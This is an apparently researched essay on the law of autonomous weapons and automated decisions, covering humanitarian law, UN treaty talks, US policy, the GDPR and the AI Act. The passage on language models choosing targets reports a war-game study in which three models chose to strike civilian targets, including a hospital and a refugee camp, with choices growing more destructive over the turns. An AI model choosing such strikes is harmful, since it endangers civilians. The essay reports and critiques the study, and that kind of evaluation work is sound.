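A different test applies if the man with the metal object is in a war zone. If he is an enemy soldier, the other side may attack him even if he poses no immediate threat, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A machine that only has to recognise enemy tanks in an empty desert therefore has a much simpler legal task than the robot in the shopping centre.

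If he is a civilian, the principle of distinction forbids an attack unless he is taking a direct part in the fighting. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) uses guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross to show how much judgement it takes to decide whether he is. To count as direct participation, his act must be likely to harm a side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. It must cause the harm in one causal step. He must also intend it to help one side at the expense of the other.

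A man burying a bomb to destroy an army convoy meets all three conditions and a farmer laying an irrigation pipe meets none, but the two may look the same on a drone's camera. A shopkeeper who carries a rifle to protect his family from looters is dangerous but isn't fighting for either side, so software could identify his rifle correctly and still kill him unlawfully.

Proportionality means something different in war, where it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. Software may be able to estimate how many people are in a building. Military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a bridge may be very valuable if the enemy will cross it tonight and worthless if a ceasefire begins in an hour.

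Armies already use numbers for part of this judgement. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes how US forces estimated the civilian deaths that a strike would cause. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an estimate of 30 meant that the defence secretary or the president had to approve the strike. In Afghanistan in 2008, the figure for strikes in cities was reportedly 35. These thresholds determined who had to approve a strike, but a strike below them could still be unlawful. Even five civilian deaths would be excessive if the target were a single parked lorry of little importance.

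The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. A drone that nobody can contact after launch would have to call off the attack itself.

### When both bodies of law apply

Human rights law continues to apply in war alongside humanitarian law. The UN Human Rights Committee considers the two complementary, and it generally regards killing in accordance with humanitarian law as not arbitrary. But an attack that ignores distinction, proportionality or precaution also violates Article 6.

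Humanitarian law and human rights law can still give different answers. Humanitarian law allows an army to kill a sleeping enemy soldier, while the police test in human rights law would forbid it because he poses no immediate threat. Lawyers first try to interpret the rules so that they agree. If that fails, the International Court of Justice gives priority to the more specialised rule, which on a battlefield is usually humanitarian law. The further an operation is from active fighting, the more human rights law matters. If an occupying army sent the shopping-centre robot to patrol a quiet town, the police test would probably govern most of what it did. Governments often disagree about whether an armed conflict exists, especially in counterterrorism, and therefore about which test applies.

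Shany and Shereshevsky argue that even during combat, human rights law could be the more specialised law on human control of weapons. Humanitarian law has no rule for or against such control, just as it has little on privacy or data protection, where some scholars already use human rights law to fill the gaps. If the right to life includes a right to live with dignity, as the Committee holds, it may require human control without contradicting humanitarian law.

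The argument treats the silence of humanitarian law as a gap, but a government could equally treat it as permission. The International Court of Justice found in 1996 that no rule makes the legality of a weapon depend on specific authorisation. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that states may not accept their argument, and that it is doubtful whether human rights law requires human control. They also accept that much better results from machines could outweigh this argument, as with their argument from choice.

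A less controversial effect of human rights law in war is to demand information from states. The Committee says states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, how they identify targets and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. A state might be unable to comply if its targeting system had learned its own criteria from data.

### Language models choosing targets

Drinkall tested how three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, would choose targets in a simulated air war. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to bombing. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets,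 including a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model played 30 simulations, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about a sixth | 14.77 |

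Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful. A bridge is a legitimate target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage, but the attack must also be proportionate. The strikes on civilian targets are more alarming. The list described these targets accurately, so if a model chose the refugee camp, it was not because the camp had been misidentified as a barracks, and better sensors would not have prevented the choice.

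The choices also became more destructive over time. Drinkall used three real attacks to estimate the death toll for a strike on each civilian and dual-use target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average estimated toll per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one decision, at the start of a crisis, would not have shown this increase.

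Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. But an officer who deliberately bombed a hospital once in every 70 decisions would face a court martial. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and the difference in civilian strikes was statistically clear only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. Drinkall did not test human officers, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better. Newer models have replaced all three, and armies might retrain a commercial model before using it. The experiment is good evidence that general-purpose models of that generation were unfit to choose targets, but it does not show that no machine could be fit to do so. It is also a reason to test later models over many turns.

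### Whether a person has to decide

Asaro argues that a machine should not start an attack on its own, even if it observed distinction and proportionality better than any soldier. He holds that killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that nothing can guarantee this without human control, supervision and responsibility. This is weaker than the claim people sometimes attribute to him, that a killing without a human decision is arbitrary by definition.

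He argues that legal rules need interpretation, and that people keep a legal system fair by questioning whether a rule suits a particular case. He regards due process as essentially a right to this kind of public, human deliberation. In his view, an official may delegate a decision to another responsible person while continuing to supervise them, but can't delegate it to a machine, because a machine is not a responsible agent. If a machine is better than soldiers at recognising civilians, he thinks the soldiers should use it as an adviser.

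That last suggestion is the most persuasive, because it would keep most of the benefit of an accurate machine without letting it decide. It works less well against an incoming missile, which leaves no time for advice. The demand for a guarantee is too strong, since humans can't guarantee that a killing isn't arbitrary either. The comparison with due process fits a courtroom better than a battlefield, where the target never gets a hearing, whether the attacker is a human or a machine.

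The stronger claim, that such killings are arbitrary by definition, is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 65. If every killing without a human decision were arbitrary, no such killing by an autonomous weapon could conform with Article 6, and the Committee would have had little reason to add its condition.

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reached a similar conclusion from administrative law, which controls how officials use their powers. Their 2016 chapter treated war as a way for a state to exercise power over individuals, including foreigners. In many legal systems, an official who has discretion must use it. A licensing officer, for example, may adopt a policy of refusing applicants with criminal records but must still be willing to consider an unusual case. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that a state that deploys an autonomous weapon binds its discretion in advance, because the weapon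 applies earlier decisions and can't genuinely reconsider them when it meets a particular person.

This explains what could be wrong with a machine that makes no mistakes. It fits policing well, because police have authority over the man in the shopping centre and owe him consideration as an individual. It is more controversial in war, because humanitarian law does not clearly give enemy soldiers a right to individual consideration. If they had one, a lot of artillery fire would violate it.

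Michael Schmitt and Eric Talbot Jensen, both former US military lawyers, reject the idea that the law of war requires human judgement. Schmitt argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. A weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians would be unlawful in a city, but a commander could lawfully use it in a remote desert or on the high seas where there are no civilians. In a 2020 article Jensen called the supposed requirement erroneous. On this view the law protects civilians by demanding certain results, and if a machine achieves them more reliably than a person, requiring human judgement only adds human error.

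The text of the law gives this view considerable support. No treaty on the conduct of war expressly requires a person to approve each target, and even Shany and Shereshevsky find it hard to argue that existing humanitarian law prohibits autonomous weapons. Asaro replies that the drafters assumed people would do the fighting and addressed the rules to them. They did, but this doesn't show that they rejected the alternative, because they never imagined it.

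But the legality of an attack depends on what the attacker expected as well as on the results. Proportionality requires weighing the expected harm against the anticipated advantage, so somebody has to form those expectations. A commander who recklessly shells a crowded market breaks the law even if every shell fails to explode, while one who acts on careful but mistaken intelligence may not break it even if civilians die. Drinkall cites the humanitarian lawyer Marco Sassòli's point that the law of war is addressed only to human beings, so a machine can neither obey nor violate it.

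Schmitt and Jensen can accept this and answer that the commander forms the expectation before launch. That seems right if she sends a drone to attack tanks in a valley within the next ten minutes. It is much less convincing if the drone will patrol a province for a month, because she can't know who will be living beside its targets when it attacks. So the existing law of war seems to require human judgement about each attack, though not necessarily about each target. The treaties leave open how much time and territory a single "attack" may cover.

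### The public conscience

Opponents of autonomous weapons often invoke the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. States have repeated it in later treaties, including the 1977 protocol. Under the clause, when no treaty covers a situation, people remain protected by principles derived from custom, "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". Since no treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, opponents argue that the clause applies to them.

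Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit anything by itself or only helps them interpret other rules. Shany and Shereshevsky think it could support a requirement of human control but see two dangers in relying on it. First, states may refuse to follow a rule that lawyers have derived from a general principle. States largely rejected 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross that used the principles of humanity and military necessity to argue that forces should use the least harmful means even against lawful targets. Second, governments may argue that if humanity can create new restrictions, military necessity can create new permissions, for example to attack an armed group's financial assets or to keep out humanitarian relief.

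It is also hard to find out what the public conscience dictates. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 internet users, conducted between January and March 2026 in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, they rated lowest a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom.

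The same people also rated their agreement with general statements about such weapons, again from 1 to 7. Their answers look very different.

| | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control | Lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable | The autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
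| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 |

A campaigner could cite the first two columns as proof that the public conscience condemns these weapons, and a defence minister could cite the third column in reply. Respondents may have pictured different situations. The item about the defence system mentions enemy units on a battlefield, which suggests tanks and an invading army, while the statement about life and death suggests a machine choosing a person. Jungherr and colleagues expect that answers about an offensive weapon would have matched people's principled opposition to lethal autonomy more closely. Between 23% and 33% of respondents in these three countries gave no rating for the system, so many may have had no settled opinion.

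People's views on whether AI benefits society predicted their view of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as their principled opposition to lethal autonomy did. If opinions about killing by machine partly follow opinions about AI in general, they could change as people get used to the technology. Sparrow admitted this weakness in his own argument from convention. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of war.

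A poll is not quite the same as a public conscience, since majorities have sometimes approved of things that most people now find appalling. The survey is evidence of strong support for the principle that people should control life-and-death decisions, but much weaker evidence that the public wants to prohibit every weapon that would break that principle. A court with only the Martens Clause and these figures would struggle to say which weapons were unlawful, and Shany and Shereshevsky themselves would prefer states to write a specific rule.

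## What limits have governments accepted on weapons that choose their targets?

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but a state that uses them must still follow the general law of war and respect the right to life. It must also obey any treaty it has joined on a particular kind of weapon, so a party to the ban on anti-personnel mines can't escape it by adding software to a mine. Nearly everything else governments have agreed about autonomous weapons is a political commitment that isn't legally binding, though a government that breaks one may lose trust or influence.

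### Reviewing a weapon before using it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons before using them. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that finds and attacks artillery by itself. Its lawyers first ask whether any rule bans the drone, for example because nobody can direct it at a specific military target. If no rule does, they consider how the army expects to use it. Tests might show that the drone is reliable in open country but in towns often mistakes lorries carrying pipes for guns. The lawyers could then approve it for open country only, and commanders would still have to judge whether each attack was lawful.

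The weakness of this system is that each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 doesn't require it to publish the result or let anyone else check it, and few of the protocol's more than 170 parties have said publicly that they have a formal review procedure. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the US military reviews new weapons under its own rules. Also, if the supplier retrains the drone's software a month after the lawyers approve it, the army may be using a version that nobody has reviewed.

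### The principles of 2019

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The parties also agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that there should be safeguards against hacking and theft by terrorists, and that policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human.

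The principles are not binding, but the United States, Russia and China all accepted them, so none of them can easily blame a massacre on a drone alone. However, the principle on responsibility can be met with very little human control. A general could send drones to hunt for targets across a province for a month, formally accept responsibility for whatever they did, and claim to have followed the principle.

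### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement. Their December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, a two-part design that many states support.

The draft would ban weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, including inherently indiscriminate ones. It would also ban the use of weapons whose effects the attacker can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. For the remaining weapons, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also make sure the system can't significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement, and that someone can deactivate it in time. Under these rules, an army might set its artillery drone to search one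 valley for 20 minutes, attack no more than two guns and then shut down. The draft also asks states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets, which would help with the retrained drone.

The bans are less strict than they sound, because the law of war already forbids using a weapon that can't be used lawfully. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed its own, stricter two-part treaty. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and every autonomous weapon that targets people, however accurate. One reason is the ethical view that software should not determine who lives and dies. Another is the legal concern that soldiers, unlike tanks, can surrender or be badly wounded, and software may fail to detect this.

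| Weapon | Draft of December 2025 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose effects its user can't predict | Banned | Banned |
| Drone that accurately picks out enemy soldiers | Not banned, though states should restrict autonomous weapons to military objects | Banned |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allowed with limits | Allowed with limits |

The two proposals differ most over drones that accurately pick out soldiers, which are also the focus of the arguments from dignity. If those arguments are right, the experts' draft leaves out the most important ban.

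The draft also became weaker during the talks. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have banned the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 version says only that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and that states "should" ensure it. Under the later wording, a government could argue that its drone complies with the law without much human control.

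On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a revised text by consensus. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute, but it still considered the text a solid basis for a treaty (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

The definition in the new text may prove useful. A United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the group adopted it, the chair stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even if its maker advertised it as a supervised one. The chair also distinguished a category of targets, such as tanks in general, from a particular formation that the attackers themselves have identified. US policy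 makes a similar distinction, and both are hard to apply when a formation scatters before the drones arrive.

Turkey responded that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. It would review weapons only as its own obligations required, and it did not take "control and human judgment" to mean constant human control of a weapon. Governments can probably agree more easily on a text that each can interpret in this way, but such a text does little to restrain them.

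### What each side wanted in Geneva

The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations, leading to a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Supporters of a treaty argued that the existing law was written without automated targeting in mind. Austria added that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that the technology was advancing too quickly for more open-ended discussion.

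Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applied fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from war. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, the legal news site Jurist reported. American delegations have argued for years that existing law is adequate and that more precise weapons could spare civilians, which is essentially Arkin's argument. Both countries also have a self-interested reason, since they are among the leading developers of such weapons and want fewer restrictions, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

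China told the preparatory meeting that it supported the continuing development of rules within the convention, and it has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But in a 2022 paper it called such weapons "unacceptable" only if they operate without any human involvement, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond human expectations. A ban on weapons that meet all four conditions might cover almost nothing, because no sensible army would want to buy them.

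In August, the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a binding treaty, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The organisation wanted rules that would preserve "meaningful human control", though what that standard requires is disputed.

Existing law does apply to autonomous weapons, as Russia argues, but a treaty could settle what that law leaves open, such as how long a drone may search and over how large an area. It would be hard to enforce, because a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one and inspectors might see no difference. States that kept to the treaty could also be at a disadvantage if an enemy jammed the radio links to their drones. These are serious objections to a badly designed treaty, but a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would at least make it unlawful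 to build, sell and train with weapons for that purpose, and those activities are easier to detect than a software change.

### The outcome

On 29 October, shortly before the conference, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution that called for negotiations on "an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. The resolution didn't specify whether the instrument should be binding, which may be why 163 countries voted for it when the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 that supported a binding one or were open to it.

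The 163 votes could not settle the matter because the convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Negotiators then argued through the night over a few words, finishing after four in the morning on 21 November.

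The parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but left open whether it will be a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the agreement a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

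Both reactions are reasonable. The parties have agreed to draft something for the first time after more than a decade of talks, but the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028 too. Even if they don't, a protocol will bind only the states that join it. Løvold points out that the convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003. But the method can work. In 1995 the parties agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, though few armies had much interest in keeping them.

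Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as groups of states frustrated with the same consensus rule did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also start without them, so it would not restrain the armies that worry its supporters most. It might still discourage other countries from buying such weapons, and it would give courts and campaigners a clear rule to cite.

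### American policy

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, longer than almost any other country. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires that the design of these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. US officials say "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander's decision about when and where to launch a drone might be enough. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt from this senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive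 it for an urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without the approval of Congress or other countries.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgement. That seems to go too far, because the memo did not formally repeal Directive 3000.09, and a Pentagon contract with OpenAI from the end of February still cited the 2023 version. In the memo, issued on 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a strategy for adopting AI quickly, told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and rejected suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. Human Rights Watch has a better case that the memo changed the Pentagon's priorities. Even if the directive's wording stays the same,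 officials under orders to remove obstacles to AI may read its requirement of "appropriate" human judgement more loosely than their predecessors did.

The memo's terms led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but he accepted that the country might eventually need them for its defence. He was therefore objecting to the models' current reliability, which could improve, rather than to machines ever deciding to kill. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations.

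On 27 February Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon quickly reached its agreement with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". According to OpenAI, the contract also bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because the Pentagon writes that policy, it can weaken the restriction by changing the policy. Anthropic sued over the designation, and in March a federal judge in California blocked it while the case continued. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law.

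The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how a country defends itself. But that argument is weaker when the government's own limit depends on the meaning of one adjective in an internal directive. A company's refusal is also an unreliable limit, since the Pentagon quickly found another supplier.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using them. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

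The 2022 declaration is broader because it also covers the information behind the decision. If an AI system reports that 200 missiles will land in ten minutes and a president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, but has based it almost entirely on the system's report. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. A promise that covers only the final decision would allow a government to replace an officer in Petrov's role with software.

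None of these statements is a treaty, and no inspector checks whether governments follow them. Biden left office two months after his meeting with Xi, and a later leader of either country could abandon the position. The US Congress gave it a little legal backing in its defence act for 2025, which states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The act sets no penalty for departing from this policy.

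Russia joined neither statement. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which can reportedly pass on launch orders if an attack has killed the country's leaders, though most accounts say that officers in a bunker must still act before any missile is launched. Leaders probably find it fairly easy to promise human control over nuclear launches because few of them want a computer to make that decision for them. They would give up more by making the same promise about drones, since a drone that has to wait for a person's approval is useless once the enemy jams its radio.

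## Is there a right to a human decision in courts, health care and public services?

Many people already depend on software for a loan, a welfare payment or a place in a nursing home. Some laws give people a right to have a human involved in such decisions. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

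### What Article 22 prohibits

Under Article 22, people have a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right works as a prohibition, so an organisation can violate it even if nobody complains.

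Suppose that Maria, whose hospital's software gave the last intensive care bed to another patient, lives in the EU. The allocation is clearly a decision, and its effect is significant because she could die without the bed. The GDPR's own examples are much milder, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It is harder to say whether the decision was "solely" automated. Article 22 applies if the software assigned the bed and the staff simply followed the instruction, but not if a doctor considered the software's ranking together with what she had seen of both patients and then chose. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token check doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

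There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision entirely to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So people often get human review only after the machine has decided. That may be enough for a refused loan, but Maria could die before anyone reads her complaint.

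The rules are stricter for health data, where a contract is not enough. The hospital would need either Maria's explicit consent, which she could hardly give freely while lying on a stretcher, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If a parliament passed such a law with suitable safeguards, the software could lawfully decide who got the bed. Article 22 makes it harder to automate decisions, but it doesn't reserve any decision absolutely for humans.

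### When a score counts as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by looking at how others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, rather than SCHUFA itself, made the decisions about contracts.

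The CJEU rejected this defence. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with poor scores. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the agency could say it hadn't made the decision and the bank could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applied.

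Decision-support systems of any kind can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person makes the final decision. But the judgment doesn't establish how strongly a system must influence that decision. OQ's case was easy because the banks nearly always followed the score. It is much less clear how a court should rule on a bank that follows it 70% of the time.

### What an explanation must contain

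The CJEU dealt with explanations of automated decisions in a case about a phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for instance, tell her how different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because a customer could not make much use of the formulas. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or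 a data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law must not give trade secrets automatic priority.

This kind of explanation helps people find mistakes. If the customer learns that the agency recorded her as unemployed and that having a job would have changed the result, she can send in a payslip. The explanation helps less if the data are correct but she thinks the rule itself is unfair.

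### A proposal to relax the prohibition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi wrote in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change could have made it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* that the EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition in principle. An early compromise text among the member states dropped the change.

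The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Article 22 remains as it is until the two sides agree on a final text. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed its version in 2025. British organisations may now leave most decisions entirely to machines if they provide safeguards, though a stricter rule still covers sensitive data such as health records.

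### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems as well as the decisions. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, including software that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits or health services, sorts emergency patients, or helps judges apply the law to the facts.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should question it. Article 14 does not require a person to make each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, where two people must separately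 confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even if a human made the final decision, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a different decision.

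Amendments that were in force by the end of July 2026 postponed many of these rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 14, for stand-alone systems in areas such as benefits, employment and justice | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading |

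It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The amendments postpone the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include Article 14 but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. A company could therefore argue that it owes no explanations until December 2027.

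The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the GDPR doesn't cover national security. An EU resident who is refused a €10 phone contract therefore has a clearer legal claim to human involvement in that decision than an enemy soldier has in the decision to kill him.

### An algorithm in the nursing home

In health care, a decision to stop paying for care can come close to deciding whether a patient lives. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old American, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to his family's lawsuit, his insurer, UnitedHealth, stopped paying for his nursing-home care while he still needed it. His family paid for about a year, until he died.

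The families of Lokken and another patient filed the lawsuit in 2023 over nH Predict, a program that predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing them with earlier patients in a database. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to override doctors and cut off care it owed to members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are federally funded private insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson said the tool guides families and carers and doesn't make coverage decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from the trade publication Becker's.

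SCHUFA made much the same defence, and the CJEU's test would be useful here too, although it doesn't bind American courts. The important evidence is how closely staff followed the prediction. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news site STAT that managers had told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected, which is about four hours for a 17-day stay. If that report is right, employees had very little room to disagree with the algorithm, whatever their job descriptions said.

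The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and that more than 90% of the denials they appeal are reversed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so these figures don't show that 90% of all denials were wrong. But a right to contest a decision achieves little if almost nobody uses it, and people who are old, ill and have just lost their care are badly placed to appeal.

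In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The families' claim to a human decision thus rests largely on the wording of an insurance policy, which an insurer can rewrite.

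No court has yet decided whether the algorithm cut off anyone's care. In March 2026 a magistrate judge largely sided with the families and ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August the two sides were still arguing about whether the company could add a new defence, according to the families' *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) set a deadline of April 2027 for questioning expert witnesses, and the court has since moved some of the deadlines, so a verdict is probably a long way off.

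### Reserving refusals for clinicians

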